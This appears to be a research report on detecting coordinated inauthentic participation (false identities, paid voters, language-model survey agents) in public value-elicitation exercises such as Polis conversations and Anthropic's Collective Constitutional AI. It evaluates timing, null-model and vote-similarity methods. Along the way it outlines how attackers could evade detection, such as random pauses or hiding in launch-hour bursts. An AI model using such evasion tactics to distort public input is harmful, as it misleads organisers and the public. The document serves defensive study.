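# Detecting coordinated inauthentic participation in exercises that collect people's values

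## What is being collected, and what counts as coordinated inauthentic participation?

A value-elicitation exercise is a survey, vote or online conversation that collects people's values or preferences so that an organiser can combine them into one result. Governments have run such exercises before writing regulation, political movements before writing a programme, and AI companies to decide how a chatbot should behave. Coordinated inauthentic participation means responses that follow a common controller or plan that hides who is taking part or how many people are involved. For example, one person may answer forty times under forty names, or a client may pay strangers to vote as told. Social media platforms have looked for similar groups for years, using the timing of posts, matching behaviour, account records and statistical tests for anomalies. Most of those techniques were developed for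 accounts with long histories. People who answer a survey or join an online consultation usually take part once, for a few minutes, so detection depends heavily on what data the organiser has about them.

### A constitution for a chatbot

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a list of written principles, called the constitution, to steer the model's behaviour. Anthropic employees had written the existing list, and the experiment replaced it with one from the public.

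*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population in age, gender, income and geography. Two multiple-choice questions screened candidates by asking which topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month and which news articles they had read in the past four months. Only people who selected generative AI in both answers were invited. Pilots without these questions had drawn "spammy submissions". In its blog post on the exercise, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic blamed confusion and gave the example of a rambling sentence about somebody's vacation. A confused person, a bored person and a crude script can all produce text like that. The screening questions cannot distinguish between them, because any person or script that selects generative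 AI in both answers gets through.

Participants then used a modified version of the open-source platform Polis to vote on short statements such as "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive". The organisers supplied 21 starting statements and required each participant to cast 30 votes before adding their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (Both accounts state an average of 34 votes per person, but the published totals give 38. Neither account explains the gap, though a larger pool of participants before data cleaning would account for it.) CIP alone moderated the statements, using criteria fixed beforehand, and removed those that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

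Moderation and the 30-vote minimum act on what people write, so neither stops a false identity that only votes. Anthropic also removed "invalid participants and comments" before the analysis. Its post did not define "invalid", but the company published the code and the data from before and after the removal, and noted that the final numbers differ slightly from the raw ones. Protection against one person taking part twice seems to have come mostly from the recruitment. Anthropic had considered finding participants through social media advertisements, newspaper articles or its own networks, but chose the survey company because it wanted a representative sample. This also meant that people came in by invitation rather than through a public link that anyone could follow.

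Huang and colleagues then used the votes to choose statements for training. They ranked the statements by a bridging score, which is higher for statements supported by people who usually disagree with each other. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged near-duplicates and reworded each result as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 principles that resulted. During training, a grader model compared pairs of candidate responses and picked the one more consistent with a principle, and the chatbot learned from those picks.

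Anthropic trained two small research models that differed only in their constitution. The one trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. The effect was modest, but the votes of about a thousand people had measurably changed how a language model behaves. The instructions had told participants that the result would be used to train one. Anybody with an interest in the outcome had a reason to interfere. Each statement also received far fewer votes, on average, than there were participants. Even if nobody had voted on the statements that CIP removed, the 275 it kept would have averaged 139 votes each.

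CIP hopes that communities around the world will train their own models this way. Many would presumably do so without a commercial survey company to screen participants.

### What a participant sees and what Polis keeps

A Polis participant opens a link and sees one statement at a time, with buttons to agree, disagree or pass and a count of the statements that remain. Participants can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, describes how the software handles statements and votes. Participants cannot choose which statement comes next. Most versions of the software draw it at random, favouring statements with few votes so far, though a bug made the draw uniform between March 2025 and July 2026. New statements appear immediately or only after approval, depending on the organiser's moderation setting,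 and participants never learn what happened to the statements they submitted. Polis automatically records an "agree" vote from each participant on their own statements. Participants can stop at any time.

Polis also sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes, counting only people who have cast at least seven votes or have voted on every available statement. Somebody using a false identity to influence the grouping therefore has to cast several votes, and if they use the ordinary interface, most of those votes will be on statements the software picked.

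Such an identity is easy to create. According to the documentation of The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, if the organiser does not require a login, Polis places a cookie in the browser and treats the cookie as the person. A participant who returns on a second device is counted as a second participant. The project acknowledges on its *Identity* page that someone who opens private browser windows can vote an unlimited number of times. Requiring a Facebook or Twitter login slows this down, because creating fake accounts there takes some effort, but does not prevent it. For stricter control, organisers can send each invited person a single-use link, which keeps participants anonymous and excludes everyone else.

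After the conversation, the organiser can download its data. The Computational Democracy Project's *Export* page lists five tables, two of which matter most for detection. One is a complete history of votes, which records the time, voter, statement and vote. The other is the vote matrix, which has one row per participant and one column per statement, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. A blank means that the participant did not vote on the statement, whether they saw it and closed the page or never came across it. Most of a typical matrix is blank because, as the project's *Sparse Matrix* page notes, not every participant votes on every statement.

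The listed columns include no IP address, device or browser type, or login account. Each voter is identified by a whole number that is valid only within one conversation, so an analyst who has only the export cannot tell whether voter 212 in one conversation is voter 57 in another. Gelauff adds that the exports do not record what each participant saw, and contain almost no record of when moderators acted or when the software recalculated the groups. An organiser that already knows its participants can partly fill the gap by running Polis inside its own website. The site can then attach its own identifier to each person, which The Computational Democracy Project calls an *xid*, and the export includes it with that participant's record.

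The server may hold more information for a while. Extinction Rebellion, a climate movement that uses Polis to consult its members, tells them that its servers keep IP addresses for 14 days to protect against "bad agents" and then delete them. An organiser with access to the server can therefore know considerably more than an outside researcher who has only the export, provided the organiser checks before the records are deleted. IdeaScale, a service on which people propose ideas and vote on them, by contrast includes each voter's IP address in the file of votes that organisers download.

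The Computational Democracy Project's *Gaming Polis* says that many ways of gaming the platform would be "trivial to detect in the underlying data". It does not say which, arguing that details would speed up an arms race, and it says gaming is no concern for most organisations. Withholding the details is understandable, but it leaves the claim without public evidence. The claim is most plausible for crude attacks, such as a hundred identical rows that arrive within a minute. Four columns of data provide little evidence for detecting more careful attacks.

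### How large these exercises are

There is no public index of Polis conversations, so Gelauff searched for mentions of them online. He found 293 conversations and obtained usable data for 271. His main analysis covers the 119 that had at least 100 voters and one clear period of activity. The table gives his figures per conversation.

| | Median | Middle half of conversations | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
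| Participants | 332 | 176 to 552 | 33,421 |
| Statements | 128 | 73 to 262 | 7,378 |
| Votes | 10,449 | 4,874 to 25,172 | 2,013,990 |
| Votes per participant | 32.5 | 25.4 to 51.3 | 131.4 |
| Duration in days | 11.1 | 5.6 to 18.2 | 51.9 |

These numbers probably overstate the size of the typical conversation, because Gelauff set aside 94 conversations that had fewer than 100 voters. Collective Constitutional AI had 1,002 participants, about three times the median. Exercises on other platforms fall in a similar range. Meta's Community Forum on AI chatbots had 1,545 participants, spread over four countries (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). A deliberation on AI policy at the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado.

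Gelauff dropped two of the 271 conversations (0.7 per cent) over "vote-integrity concerns", without saying what looked wrong or how he noticed. He was studying how design choices shape results and describes no systematic search for false participants. A careful manipulator would not have stood out in these files anyway. The two cases show little more than that a researcher cleaning data for another purpose found something bad enough to exclude, so 0.7 per cent should not be taken as the rate of manipulation.

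Participants in these exercises leave much less data than social media accounts do. A social media account under investigation may have posted, shared and liked thousands of times over several years. It also has a creation date, a profile, contacts and a record of ordinary behaviour from before the suspicious activity. In Gelauff's data, the median participant casts 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. In the median conversation, 89 per cent of participants have only that one session, though some may have come back on another device and been counted as new people. Only 15.8 per cent ever write a statement, so the rest leave no text to compare.

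Sparse votes also limit comparisons between participants. In a hypothetical conversation with the median values, each person would vote on about 32 of 128 statements, leaving three-quarters of the vote matrix blank. If the software drew statements at random, two participants would have voted on about eight of the same ones. But the overlap depends heavily on the organiser's choices. Gelauff found that the median participant voted on 93 per cent of the available statements in 48 conversations where the organiser admitted few new ones, compared with 15 per cent in 64 open-ended conversations. Two accomplices in an open-ended conversation may therefore have voted on hardly any of the same statements, although even honest participants in the first kind overlap on nearly all of them.

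### Who counts as inauthentic

The simplest case is one person who takes part under several identities, which computer scientists call Sybils. The organiser wants to count people, so each extra identity makes the count wrong. Someone who votes in Polis on a phone and later on a laptop also becomes two participants, without meaning to mislead anyone. The organiser has good reason to merge those two records if it can recognise them, but not to treat the person as a manipulator. The exported data may look the same whether the duplication was deliberate or accidental.

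Automated respondents range from scripts that click at random to survey agents, which use a language model to complete a questionnaire without a human. They are inauthentic in an exercise meant to collect human values, whoever runs them, but they are not necessarily coordinated. A survey panel member who lets a language model fill in the answers, to earn the fee with less effort, acts alone. A hundred members who do so independently have no common plan, although their answers may resemble one another because the same model wrote them. If a single operator runs a hundred agents to push one statement, the participation is coordinated, and the agents are also false identities, which are cheaper to run this way than by hand.

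Paid respondents are harder to classify. Commercial survey panels ordinarily pay their members, and payment alone does not make the answers false. Participation becomes inauthentic when the payer also dictates the answers and conceals the arrangement. Each respondent would then pass any check that they are a real person with a single identity, but their vote expresses the payer's preference. This is likely to be the hardest kind of inauthentic participation to find in technical records, because the devices, connections and people are all real.

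Real people who organise openly are the disputed case. Suppose a trade union sends its members the link to a consultation and recommends how to vote on six statements, and the members agree with the union or at least choose to follow it. The Computational Democracy Project argues that "extremism isn't gaming the system" and that a crowd from one opinion camp is valuable, because the people running the consultation may know less about that camp than they think. This argument is persuasive for a conversation meant to map opinions, but less so for an exercise like Collective Constitutional AI, which aimed at a representative sample of US adults. A large group from any one camp would have skewed that sample even if each member had voted sincerely.

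Under the definition used here, the union's campaign is not inauthentic, because it doesn't hide who is taking part or how many they are. Reasonable organisers disagree about whether to limit its weight anyway, which is a question of fair representation. The campaign would be inauthentic if the union invented a citizens' group and campaigned under its name. Even if the same members cast the same votes, the organiser would mistake a directed campaign for a spontaneous one.

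Openly organised participation can leave the same traces as covert coordination. The largest conversation in Gelauff's collection belonged to Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement that in 2018 asked its early supporters what it should stand for. By design, the participants all came from one broad political camp, and 26 per cent of the responses arrived within the first 24 hours. A detector that looks for sudden bursts of like-minded votes could easily flag such a conversation, even though no one had deceived anybody.

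### How to score a detector

Two numbers describe how well a technique finds inauthentic participants. Precision is the share of flagged participants who are truly inauthentic. Recall is the share of inauthentic participants whom the technique flags. Suppose that 20 of the 332 participants in a median-sized conversation are false identities, and that a detector flags 25 participants, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

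F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values than an ordinary average does, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everybody (perfect recall, low precision) or by flagging only the most obvious case. Accuracy, the share of all participants classified correctly, is much less informative here, because a detector that never flagged anyone would be 94 per cent accurate, while the detector in the example is 95 per cent accurate (317 of 332 people).

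F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which an organiser may not want. In the example, ten honest people would lose their votes in an exercise meant to hear from them. Whether missing five false identities is worse depends on how close the result was. Recall is also hard to measure in practice. Researchers can compute it when they planted the false participants themselves or have a trustworthy list of them. The organiser of a live exercise can at best investigate the people it has flagged, and seldom learns whom it missed.

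Precision also depends on how common false identities are. The example detector wrongly flags 10 of 312 honest participants, about 3 per cent. In a conversation of 332 people with only four false identities, the same detector, with the same error rates, would on average catch three of them and wrongly flag ten or eleven honest people. Its precision would fall from 0.60 to about 0.22.

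## Does the timing of responses reveal coordination?

Coordinated actions often fall close together in time. Someone who controls forty accounts usually works through them in a few sittings or leaves a script to do it overnight, and forty people who follow the same instruction tend to act within hours of receiving it. Social media companies have searched for such clusters of activity for more than a decade.

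In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) tried to separate genuine likes on Facebook pages from likes that spammers had produced for profit. They looked for "lockstep" behaviour, in which a group of users likes the same pages at about the same times. *CopyCatch* uses only data on which users liked which pages, and when. Since it ignores names, text and profiles, a convincing profile doesn't help a spammer evade it.

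A year later, the SynchroTrap system extended the search to other kinds of action. According to *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, malicious accounts typically act in loose synchrony, so the system groups accounts that take similar actions at around the same time and picks out the large groups. Its targets included accounts that distort online ratings, much as a false participant distorts a vote.

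Both systems depend on repetition. Two strangers may like the same page in the same minute, but two accounts that do so on twenty pages in succession are probably connected. Slowing down helps the attacker. Some like farms (businesses that sell Facebook likes) spread their likes over longer periods and also like popular pages so that their accounts resemble ordinary users. Facebook's detection algorithms of the time did poorly against them.

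### How to build a coordination network

Researchers now usually apply the same idea by building a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose matching actions are unusually frequent or close in time, even if the accounts don't follow or message each other. An analyst builds the graph in five steps.

1. Choose a co-action, which is something that two accounts both do to the same item. On Twitter (now X) this is often reposting the same post. Sharing the same web address, using the same hashtag and mentioning the same account are other options.
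2. Choose a time window. Two reposts of the same post count as a co-action only if both fall within it. Published studies have used windows from one second to several weeks.
3. Link the accounts that co-act. In a basic version, the weight of the link is the number of different posts that both accounts reposted within the window, so a pair that reposted the same three posts in the same ten minutes gets a weight of 3.
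4. Adjust the weights and drop the weak links. Sharing a rare item is better evidence than sharing a popular one, so analysts often multiply each item by a factor such as ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 1,000 accounts, an item that 500 of them shared gets a factor of 1.10, and an item that five of them shared gets 5.30.
5. Extract clusters. A community-detection algorithm divides the graph into groups whose members have stronger links to each other than to everybody else. Someone then has to read what the groups posted, because the algorithm cannot tell a troll farm from a fan club.

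The right co-action to look for depends on the platform. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to about 793,000 election videos from 238,000 TikTok users, partly by linking users who posted within the same five-minute intervals. Several signals familiar from Twitter, including synchronised posting, revealed clusters of likely coordinated accounts. Similar video transcripts, replies and TikTok's tools for combining one's own video with somebody else's did not, probably because honest TikTok users copy and remix each other all the time. Reposts, the standard signal on Twitter, were too rare in the data to use.

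### How long should the window be?

Most studies treat the time window as a technical detail. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested how much it matters, using 14 datasets on information operations (organised campaigns to manipulate opinion) with labels identifying the accounts involved. They linked accounts that reposted the same post and repeated the analysis with seven windows, from 10 seconds to one day.

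Longer windows produced far more groups. In the china-1 dataset, the average number of groups rose from 2.9 with 10-second windows to 38 with one-hour windows and 576 with one-day windows, although the average group contained only 0.01 to 0.03 per cent of the accounts. Precision was often very high when a very short window contained a group in which most accounts were labelled. It generally fell as the window grew and the groups included more ordinary users who had reposted the same content during the day.

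However, short windows often contain no such group. In the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria campaigns, more than 80 per cent of the small windows had one, but in the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan campaigns hardly any did. Operators work at different speeds, and a one-minute window detects only those who work fast. The published precision also somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Panayiotou and colleagues calculated it only over windows in which labelled accounts already formed the majority of some group. An analyst without labels has to examine the other windows as well.

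They also tested overlapping windows, which should help when a boundary separates two reposts made a second apart. Overlaps of 50 and 80 per cent made little difference to precision or recall, but their procedure merged each window with the next before clustering, which may already have solved most of the boundary problem.

An organiser can therefore save some computing time by using time windows that don't overlap, but still has to choose their length. Researchers can try several lengths and keep the one that recovers the most labelled accounts, but the organiser of a new consultation has no labelled accounts to test against and would have to guess how fast attackers work.

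### What several kinds of action add

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replaced the fixed window with a weight that shrinks as the gap between two matching actions grows. Each match adds the following amount to the link between two accounts:

e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

Here Δt is the gap in time, n is the number of accounts that used the item, and β sets how quickly the weight decays. If β = 0.1 per minute and 11 accounts shared a web address, two accounts that shared it five minutes apart gain e^(−0.5)/10, or about 0.06, and two that shared it an hour apart gain about 0.00025. If 1,001 accounts had shared the address, the five-minute pair would gain only 0.0006. The amounts add up over items and repetitions, so accounts that often act together can have a strong link even if they never act very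 close in time.

Iannucci and colleagues built a separate network for each of four actions (retweets, hashtags, mentions and web addresses) and searched for groups across all four at once. For each action they chose the β that separated the groups most clearly, a choice that requires no labels. They then compared 20 methods on 26 labelled datasets. One of their measures was a form of precision that is higher for large groups with few outsiders. The combined method had the best average rank on this measure, 3.12, while their single-action networks had average ranks between 5.85 and 9.54.

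The combined method had only a small advantage over the best simpler method, a network of accounts that mentioned the same people within five minutes. That network had an average rank of 3.38 in this comparison, and it had the best average rank across all six measures (4.74, against 5.10 for the combined method). Combining actions seems to help mainly because nobody knows in advance which one an operation will use. The combined method also splits operations into pieces; in the UAE dataset, its best group contained no outsiders but only 3 per cent of the operation's accounts.

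### Why a null model is needed

Community detection always produces groups. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their method assigns every genuine account to some community, even when the similarities within it arose by chance. Before treating a group as suspicious, an analyst needs to know how much similarity independent people would produce. To find out, the analyst uses a null model, which describes how participants would behave if they acted independently, and measures how often that behaviour would produce the observed pattern.

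Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, started from a list in which each row records that an account used an item. Shuffling the items while keeping the accounts in place leaves each account as active and each item as popular as before, but removes any deliberate matching between accounts. Any similarity that remains comes from activity and popularity alone. A full shuffle for every comparison would take too much computation, so they approximated it with 100,000 random draws for each combination of activity levels. The p-value for a pair of accounts is roughly the share of draws that produced at least the observed similarity.

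Accounting for how active accounts are can reverse a conclusion about coordination. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fixed threshold would have flagged both. But the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the more active pair. Very active accounts share many popular hashtags even when they are not coordinating. Under the null model, the median similarity of two equally active accounts rises from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 at 500.

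Silva and colleagues also combined evidence from retweets, hashtags and web addresses. They tested eight ways of ranking accounts on nine datasets and scored each by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen account from the operation ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen control account. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The best method multiplies the p-values across the three actions and then across all of an account's partners, and its AUC averaged 0.753. Using only the smallest p-value at both stages gave an average of 0.63. Using the smallest p-value among the three actions but still multiplying across partners gave 0.746, so nearly all of the improvement comes from combining partners.

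Results varied widely between operations. The best variant ranked the accounts of one Venezuelan operation almost perfectly, but its AUC on the Iran 6 dataset was 0.34, meaning it tended to rank honest accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. The method also needs a lot of data about each account. The analysis included only accounts with at least ten relevant posts and ten different items, each used by at least ten accounts, which left about 10,000 of the original 152,000. Finally, the null model estimates each item's popularity from the same data that the operation has distorted. That matters more in a conversation of 332 people, where twenty false identities are 6 per cent of the total.

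### When each person takes part once

None of these studies used data from surveys or Polis conversations, which largely lack the main evidence, repeated coincidences in timing. Suppose that two people acting independently have a one in ten chance of acting within the same time window. The chance that they coincide on six out of six separate occasions is one in a million, but on a single occasion it is one in ten. Few Polis participants come back a second time.

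The many votes in a single Polis session are not a substitute for repeated occasions, because they all follow from one decision to take part at that moment. In Gelauff's data, the median participant in a conversation with few new statements casts 33 votes in a first session of just under four minutes, which covers nearly every statement available. Two strangers who happen to start in the same minute would vote on around thirty of the same statements within five minutes. A coordination network with a five-minute window would then give them a link of weight about 30 because of one coincidence.

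Shared actions are also weaker evidence of coordination on Polis than on social media, because users choose what to repost but Polis's software chooses which statements participants see. In Gelauff's reconstruction of the software's usual rule, a statement without votes is roughly ten times as likely to come up as an evenly divided statement with twenty votes. When an organiser approves a new statement, the people online at that moment are therefore likely to receive it soon, and their votes on it will arrive close together even if they aren't coordinating. Agora, a related platform, lets participants choose which statements to vote on, so an unusual order of votes shared by several people would be better evidence there.

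For most one-off exercises, the only timing signal left is when people arrive. The null model for arrivals has to include every honest reason for people to turn up together, starting with the time of day. Gelauff found that the busiest hour of the day accounts for about 8 per cent of a conversation's votes, and the hour twelve hours away for about 1 per cent. He also found that people return after one, two, three or four whole days at around one and a half times the rate for surrounding intervals. Daily routines are enough to explain this pattern, since someone who usually has time after dinner will also come back after dinner, but it could be mistaken for the work of a scheduled script.

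### How suspicious is a burst of arrivals?

A Polis conversation of median size and length has 332 participants over 11.1 days, or an average of about 0.2 arrivals in each ten-minute interval (about 1,598 intervals in total). If people arrive independently and at a constant rate, the number of arrivals per interval follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k arrivals is then λ^k e^(−λ) / k!, where λ is the average number per interval. At this average, the probability of ten or more arrivals in a given interval is about 3 in 100 trillion, so an organiser who saw ten would seem to have detected coordination.

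The arithmetic is correct, but people do not arrive evenly. The German movement Aufstehen received 26 per cent of its more than two million responses on the first day, an average of six votes per second over 24 hours. A movement that opens a conversation to waiting supporters should expect a similar rush.

Suppose a conversation of 332 people has the same profile, and participants arrive in the same proportions as responses. About 86 people would take part on the first day. If half of them (43) click the link within an hour of receiving the invitation, an average of about seven would arrive every ten minutes during that hour. The table shows how the assumption about honest behaviour changes the verdict on the same ten arrivals.

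| Assumed honest behaviour | Average arrivals in ten minutes | Probability of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 332 people spread evenly over 11.1 days | 0.2 | about 3 in 100 trillion |
| 86 people spread evenly over the first day | 0.6 | about 1 in a billion |
| 43 people in the hour after an invitation | 7.2 | about 1 in 5 |

The null model has to account for the hour the invitation went out, not just for a busy first day. With that hour included, the burst is ordinary, because the chance that at least one of the six intervals in the launch hour has ten or more arrivals is about 70 per cent.

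The same hour would produce many false links in a coordination network. Forty-three people form 903 pairs, and if each person starts at a random moment within the hour, about 30 pairs of strangers will start within one minute of each other. Iannucci and colleagues tested their method on a simulated population of about the same size, with six coordinated accounts and 40 honest ones, and it identified the coordinated accounts almost perfectly. But their honest accounts acted at uniformly random times over a week, unlike participants recruited by email.

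A launch also gives an attacker somewhere to hide. If an organiser investigates any interval whose count would occur by chance less than once in a thousand, four arrivals are enough to trigger a check in a quiet period with an average of 0.2. In the launch hour it takes 18. An attacker could add ten false identities to a typical interval of seven honest arrivals without setting it off. (How large a group must be before any test can find it also depends on how its members vote.)

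An organiser without records of its invitations could estimate the normal arrival rate from the arrivals themselves. This is risky because a large burst of false identities raises the estimate, which makes the burst look normal. The same problem applies to item popularity in the work of Silva and colleagues.

### What timing can still show

The gaps between votes within a session are one remaining source of evidence. A typical first session in Gelauff's data averages about one vote every nine seconds, so a script that casts 28 votes in two seconds is easy to spot. It would also be hard to find an innocent explanation for several participants having the same sequence of pauses, down to the second, but a script with random pauses avoids both patterns.

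Such a script might not reproduce the way people hesitate. Gelauff found that participants take about 10 per cent longer over a vote when they disagree with the majority, and that these votes were slower in 153 of 155 conversations. About 25 per cent of votes on the minority side took longer than ten seconds, compared with 18 per cent on the majority side. This difference is much too small to test on one person's thirty votes. Even with forty suspected identities, thirty votes each and a quarter of those votes on the minority side, the expected difference of 6.8 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. The true standard error is probably larger, because that calculation treats all the votes as independent. The absence of this pattern could support an existing suspicion, but it would not be a good way to find suspects.

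Regular spacing between arrivals is a more promising sign in quiet periods. When people arrive independently at a steady average rate, the gaps between them vary widely, with a standard deviation about as large as the average gap. A script that starts a new identity every ten minutes produces gaps with almost no variation. One person working through forty identities by hand, at four minutes each, produces forty back-to-back sessions over 160 minutes. If an honest participant arrives every 48 minutes on average, either pattern should be visible in a plot of session start and end times. In the hour after an invitation, honest sessions would hide it. An attacker could also hide much of the regularity by adding random delays between identities, which would only make the attack take longer.

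Bursts that match no known invitation are probably the most useful sign, because the organiser, unlike an outside attacker, knows when it sent emails and reminders and can find out when a newspaper or partner organisation published the link. Thirty arrivals at three in the morning, four days after the last message, deserve a closer look. They may still be honest, for example if somebody posted the link in a large group chat or people in another time zone found it. The vote records show when the burst happened but not where the link appeared, so the organiser has to ask, preferably while the people involved still remember.

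## Do votes that match too closely reveal coordination?

An attacker who spreads forty false identities over a week leaves no burst of arrivals. But the identities still have to vote for what the attacker wants, and a person who fills in the same questionnaire forty times is likely to repeat answers. Unusually similar rows in the vote matrix may therefore point to a common controller. They may also come from strangers who hold the same opinions, or who agree with statements that hardly anybody disputes.

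### Measuring agreement between two participants

The simplest measure is the share of identical votes. If two participants voted on the same 30 statements and gave the same answer to 27 of them, the share is 0.90.

Silva and colleagues compare accounts by cosine similarity, which treats each row of the matrix as a list of numbers. For votes, these are 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for a pass or a blank. The cosine of rows a and b is

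cos(a, b) = Σ aⱼbⱼ / (√Σaⱼ² × √Σbⱼ²)

where j runs over the statements. It ranges from −1 for opposite votes to 1 for identical ones, and the pair above gets (27 − 3)/30 = 0.80. Blanks make it misleading. Two participants who each cast 32 votes, share eight statements and agree on all eight get only 8/32 = 0.25, although they have never disagreed. An analyst can restrict the calculation to shared statements, but then two people who share a single statement and agree on it get a perfect 1.

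Neither measure accounts for how popular an answer is. The analyst can correct for this by subtracting the average vote on each statement from both votes, multiplying the two differences and dividing by the statement's variance. Averaging the results over the shared statements gives a corrected correlation. On a statement that splits people evenly, two matching votes contribute 1. If 95 per cent of people agree with a statement, two "agree" votes contribute only 0.05, while two "disagree" votes contribute 19. One vote of each kind always contributes −1. The correction gives more weight to matches on unpopular answers, which are stronger evidence of coordination, but it also makes the score unstable, because one shared unpopular opinion can outweigh everything else in a short session.

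### Turning pairs into groups

Two votes rarely change a result, so the organiser looks for larger groups. The strictest method groups participants only if their rows are identical. A looser method links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold, then searches the resulting graph for clusters, as with coordination networks.

Another approach plots participants as points, with similar voters close together. Singular value decomposition (SVD) summarises a large table by the few directions in which its rows differ most. Applied to a table of correlations between participants, it can give each person two coordinates. A clustering algorithm then groups the points. K-means chooses k centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. A Gaussian mixture model fits k overlapping bell-shaped distributions and estimates how likely each point is to belong to each one.

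Polis finds its opinion groups in much the same way. Gelauff explains that it projects the votes onto two dimensions with a close relative of SVD and then runs k-means. It therefore also groups honest people who think alike. The groups that Polis reports are poorly suited to detecting a small attack. The software never reports more than five groups, and it reported exactly two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. Twenty false identities among 332 participants would probably go unnoticed in a group of a hundred or more.

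### Two studies of coordinated likes

A like on social media resembles a Polis vote because it takes one click and contains no text. In *Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Likes on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and Stærk-Østergaard (2023) report buying 100 Twitter likes for $3.85. The likes put a test tweet at the top of the main feed for Danish politics for several hours.

Jahn and Rendsvig (2023), in *Towards Detecting Inauthentic Coordination in Twitter Likes Data*, looked for coordinated likes in real data. Over 30 days they recorded 47,714 users who liked 13,243 tweets with the hashtag #dkpol. They put users in the same bin only if they had liked exactly the same tweets, regardless of when. Fifty bins had at least 50 members each and together held 27 per cent of all users, and the largest had 3,217. The researchers had also bought likes, and the accounts that supplied them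 were in bins of their own, even though one like was enough to place an account in a bin.

The method could suit one-off exercises because it needs no history. However, most users in the fifty large bins had liked only one tweet. If thousands of people like the same popular tweet and nothing else under the hashtag, their records are identical whether or not anybody organised them. The researchers recognised the bought likes because they knew which tweets they had paid to promote. Nobody knows whether the likes in the other bins were coordinated, so the study cannot give precision or recall.

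Jahn and Rendsvig still consider the large bins suspicious. They assume that each further member of a bin matches the first by chance with probability 0.95, which they regard as generous. A bin of 60 then has a probability of 0.95^59, or about 0.05, and a bin of 200 about 0.00004. They call these probabilities fictitious, but the bigger problem is that the formula ignores how many people could have joined the bin. If 10,000 people each like one tweet and one in twenty of them picks the same popular one, we should expect a bin of about 500, yet the formula gives it a probability of about 1 in 130 billion.

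Real likes aren't labelled as honest or inauthentic, so Jahn and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated voters. In each round, every agent votes on whether a post is high or low quality. Honest agents decide independently and are right 65 to 95 per cent of the time. The main type of "booster" always upvotes posts that have a hidden marker and votes honestly on the rest. "Distorters" vote against their own judgement when a post has a second marker, and "lone wolves" do the same without a shared marker. The main test with a mixed population had 100 honest agents and 900 inauthentic ones of nine types, and every agent voted in all 500 rounds.

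The method maps the agents with SVD and clusters them. It treats a cluster as honest if its votes help to predict the true quality of the posts, and removes the rest. When the markers appeared on most posts, the version with the Gaussian mixture model wrongly removed 4 per cent of the honest agents and missed 3 per cent of the inauthentic ones. These figures rose to 11 and 4 per cent when the markers appeared on half the posts, and to 50 and 35 per cent when they appeared on only a tenth, so that most of the inauthentic agents usually voted honestly. More data did not protect the honest agents, as the method wrongly removed 73 per cent of them with 1,000 rounds at this last setting. The version with k-means missed 43 to 56 per cent of the inauthentic agents, depending on the setting.

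A uniform attack was much easier to detect. With 100 honest agents and 100 boosters of a single type, the mixture model missed 13 per cent of the boosters at every setting and wrongly removed at most 1 per cent of the honest agents. But even the boosters who reacted to only a tenth of the posts acted together about 50 times in 500 rounds. At the same rate, they would act together only about three times in a Polis session of 32 votes.

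The simulation also leaves out opinion camps, since its honest agents differ only through independent mistakes about quality. The last step needs a correct answer for each post, which a question about values doesn't have. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails without an agreed notion of quality, and that it could censor groups who honestly reject the chosen notion. Those groups could include any minority in a value-elicitation exercise.

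### The 85 per cent rule

Survey researchers have had a similar argument about real questionnaires. International survey projects already removed exact duplicates. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, looked for near duplicates as well, because they suspected that some interviewers or local survey firms copied genuine interviews and changed a few answers. Copying preserves the usual relationships between answers, so copied interviews pass many standard tests for invented data. Their program scores each respondent by the highest percentage of answers they share with any other respondent in the dataset (Kuriakose, *PERCENTMATCH*).

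Kuriakose and Robbins simulated 100,000 surveys to see how high the score gets without fraud. In each, 1,000 respondents answered 100 yes-or-no questions at random. The score averaged 66 per cent and never exceeded 85 per cent. It also stayed below 85 per cent when they made the questions correlated. They then checked every wave with at least 100 questions from two respected US surveys, the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the General Social Survey. Only 35 respondents, fewer than 0.05 per cent, scored above 85 per cent. They concluded that a survey probably contains falsified data if more than 5 per cent of its respondents score above 85 per cent.

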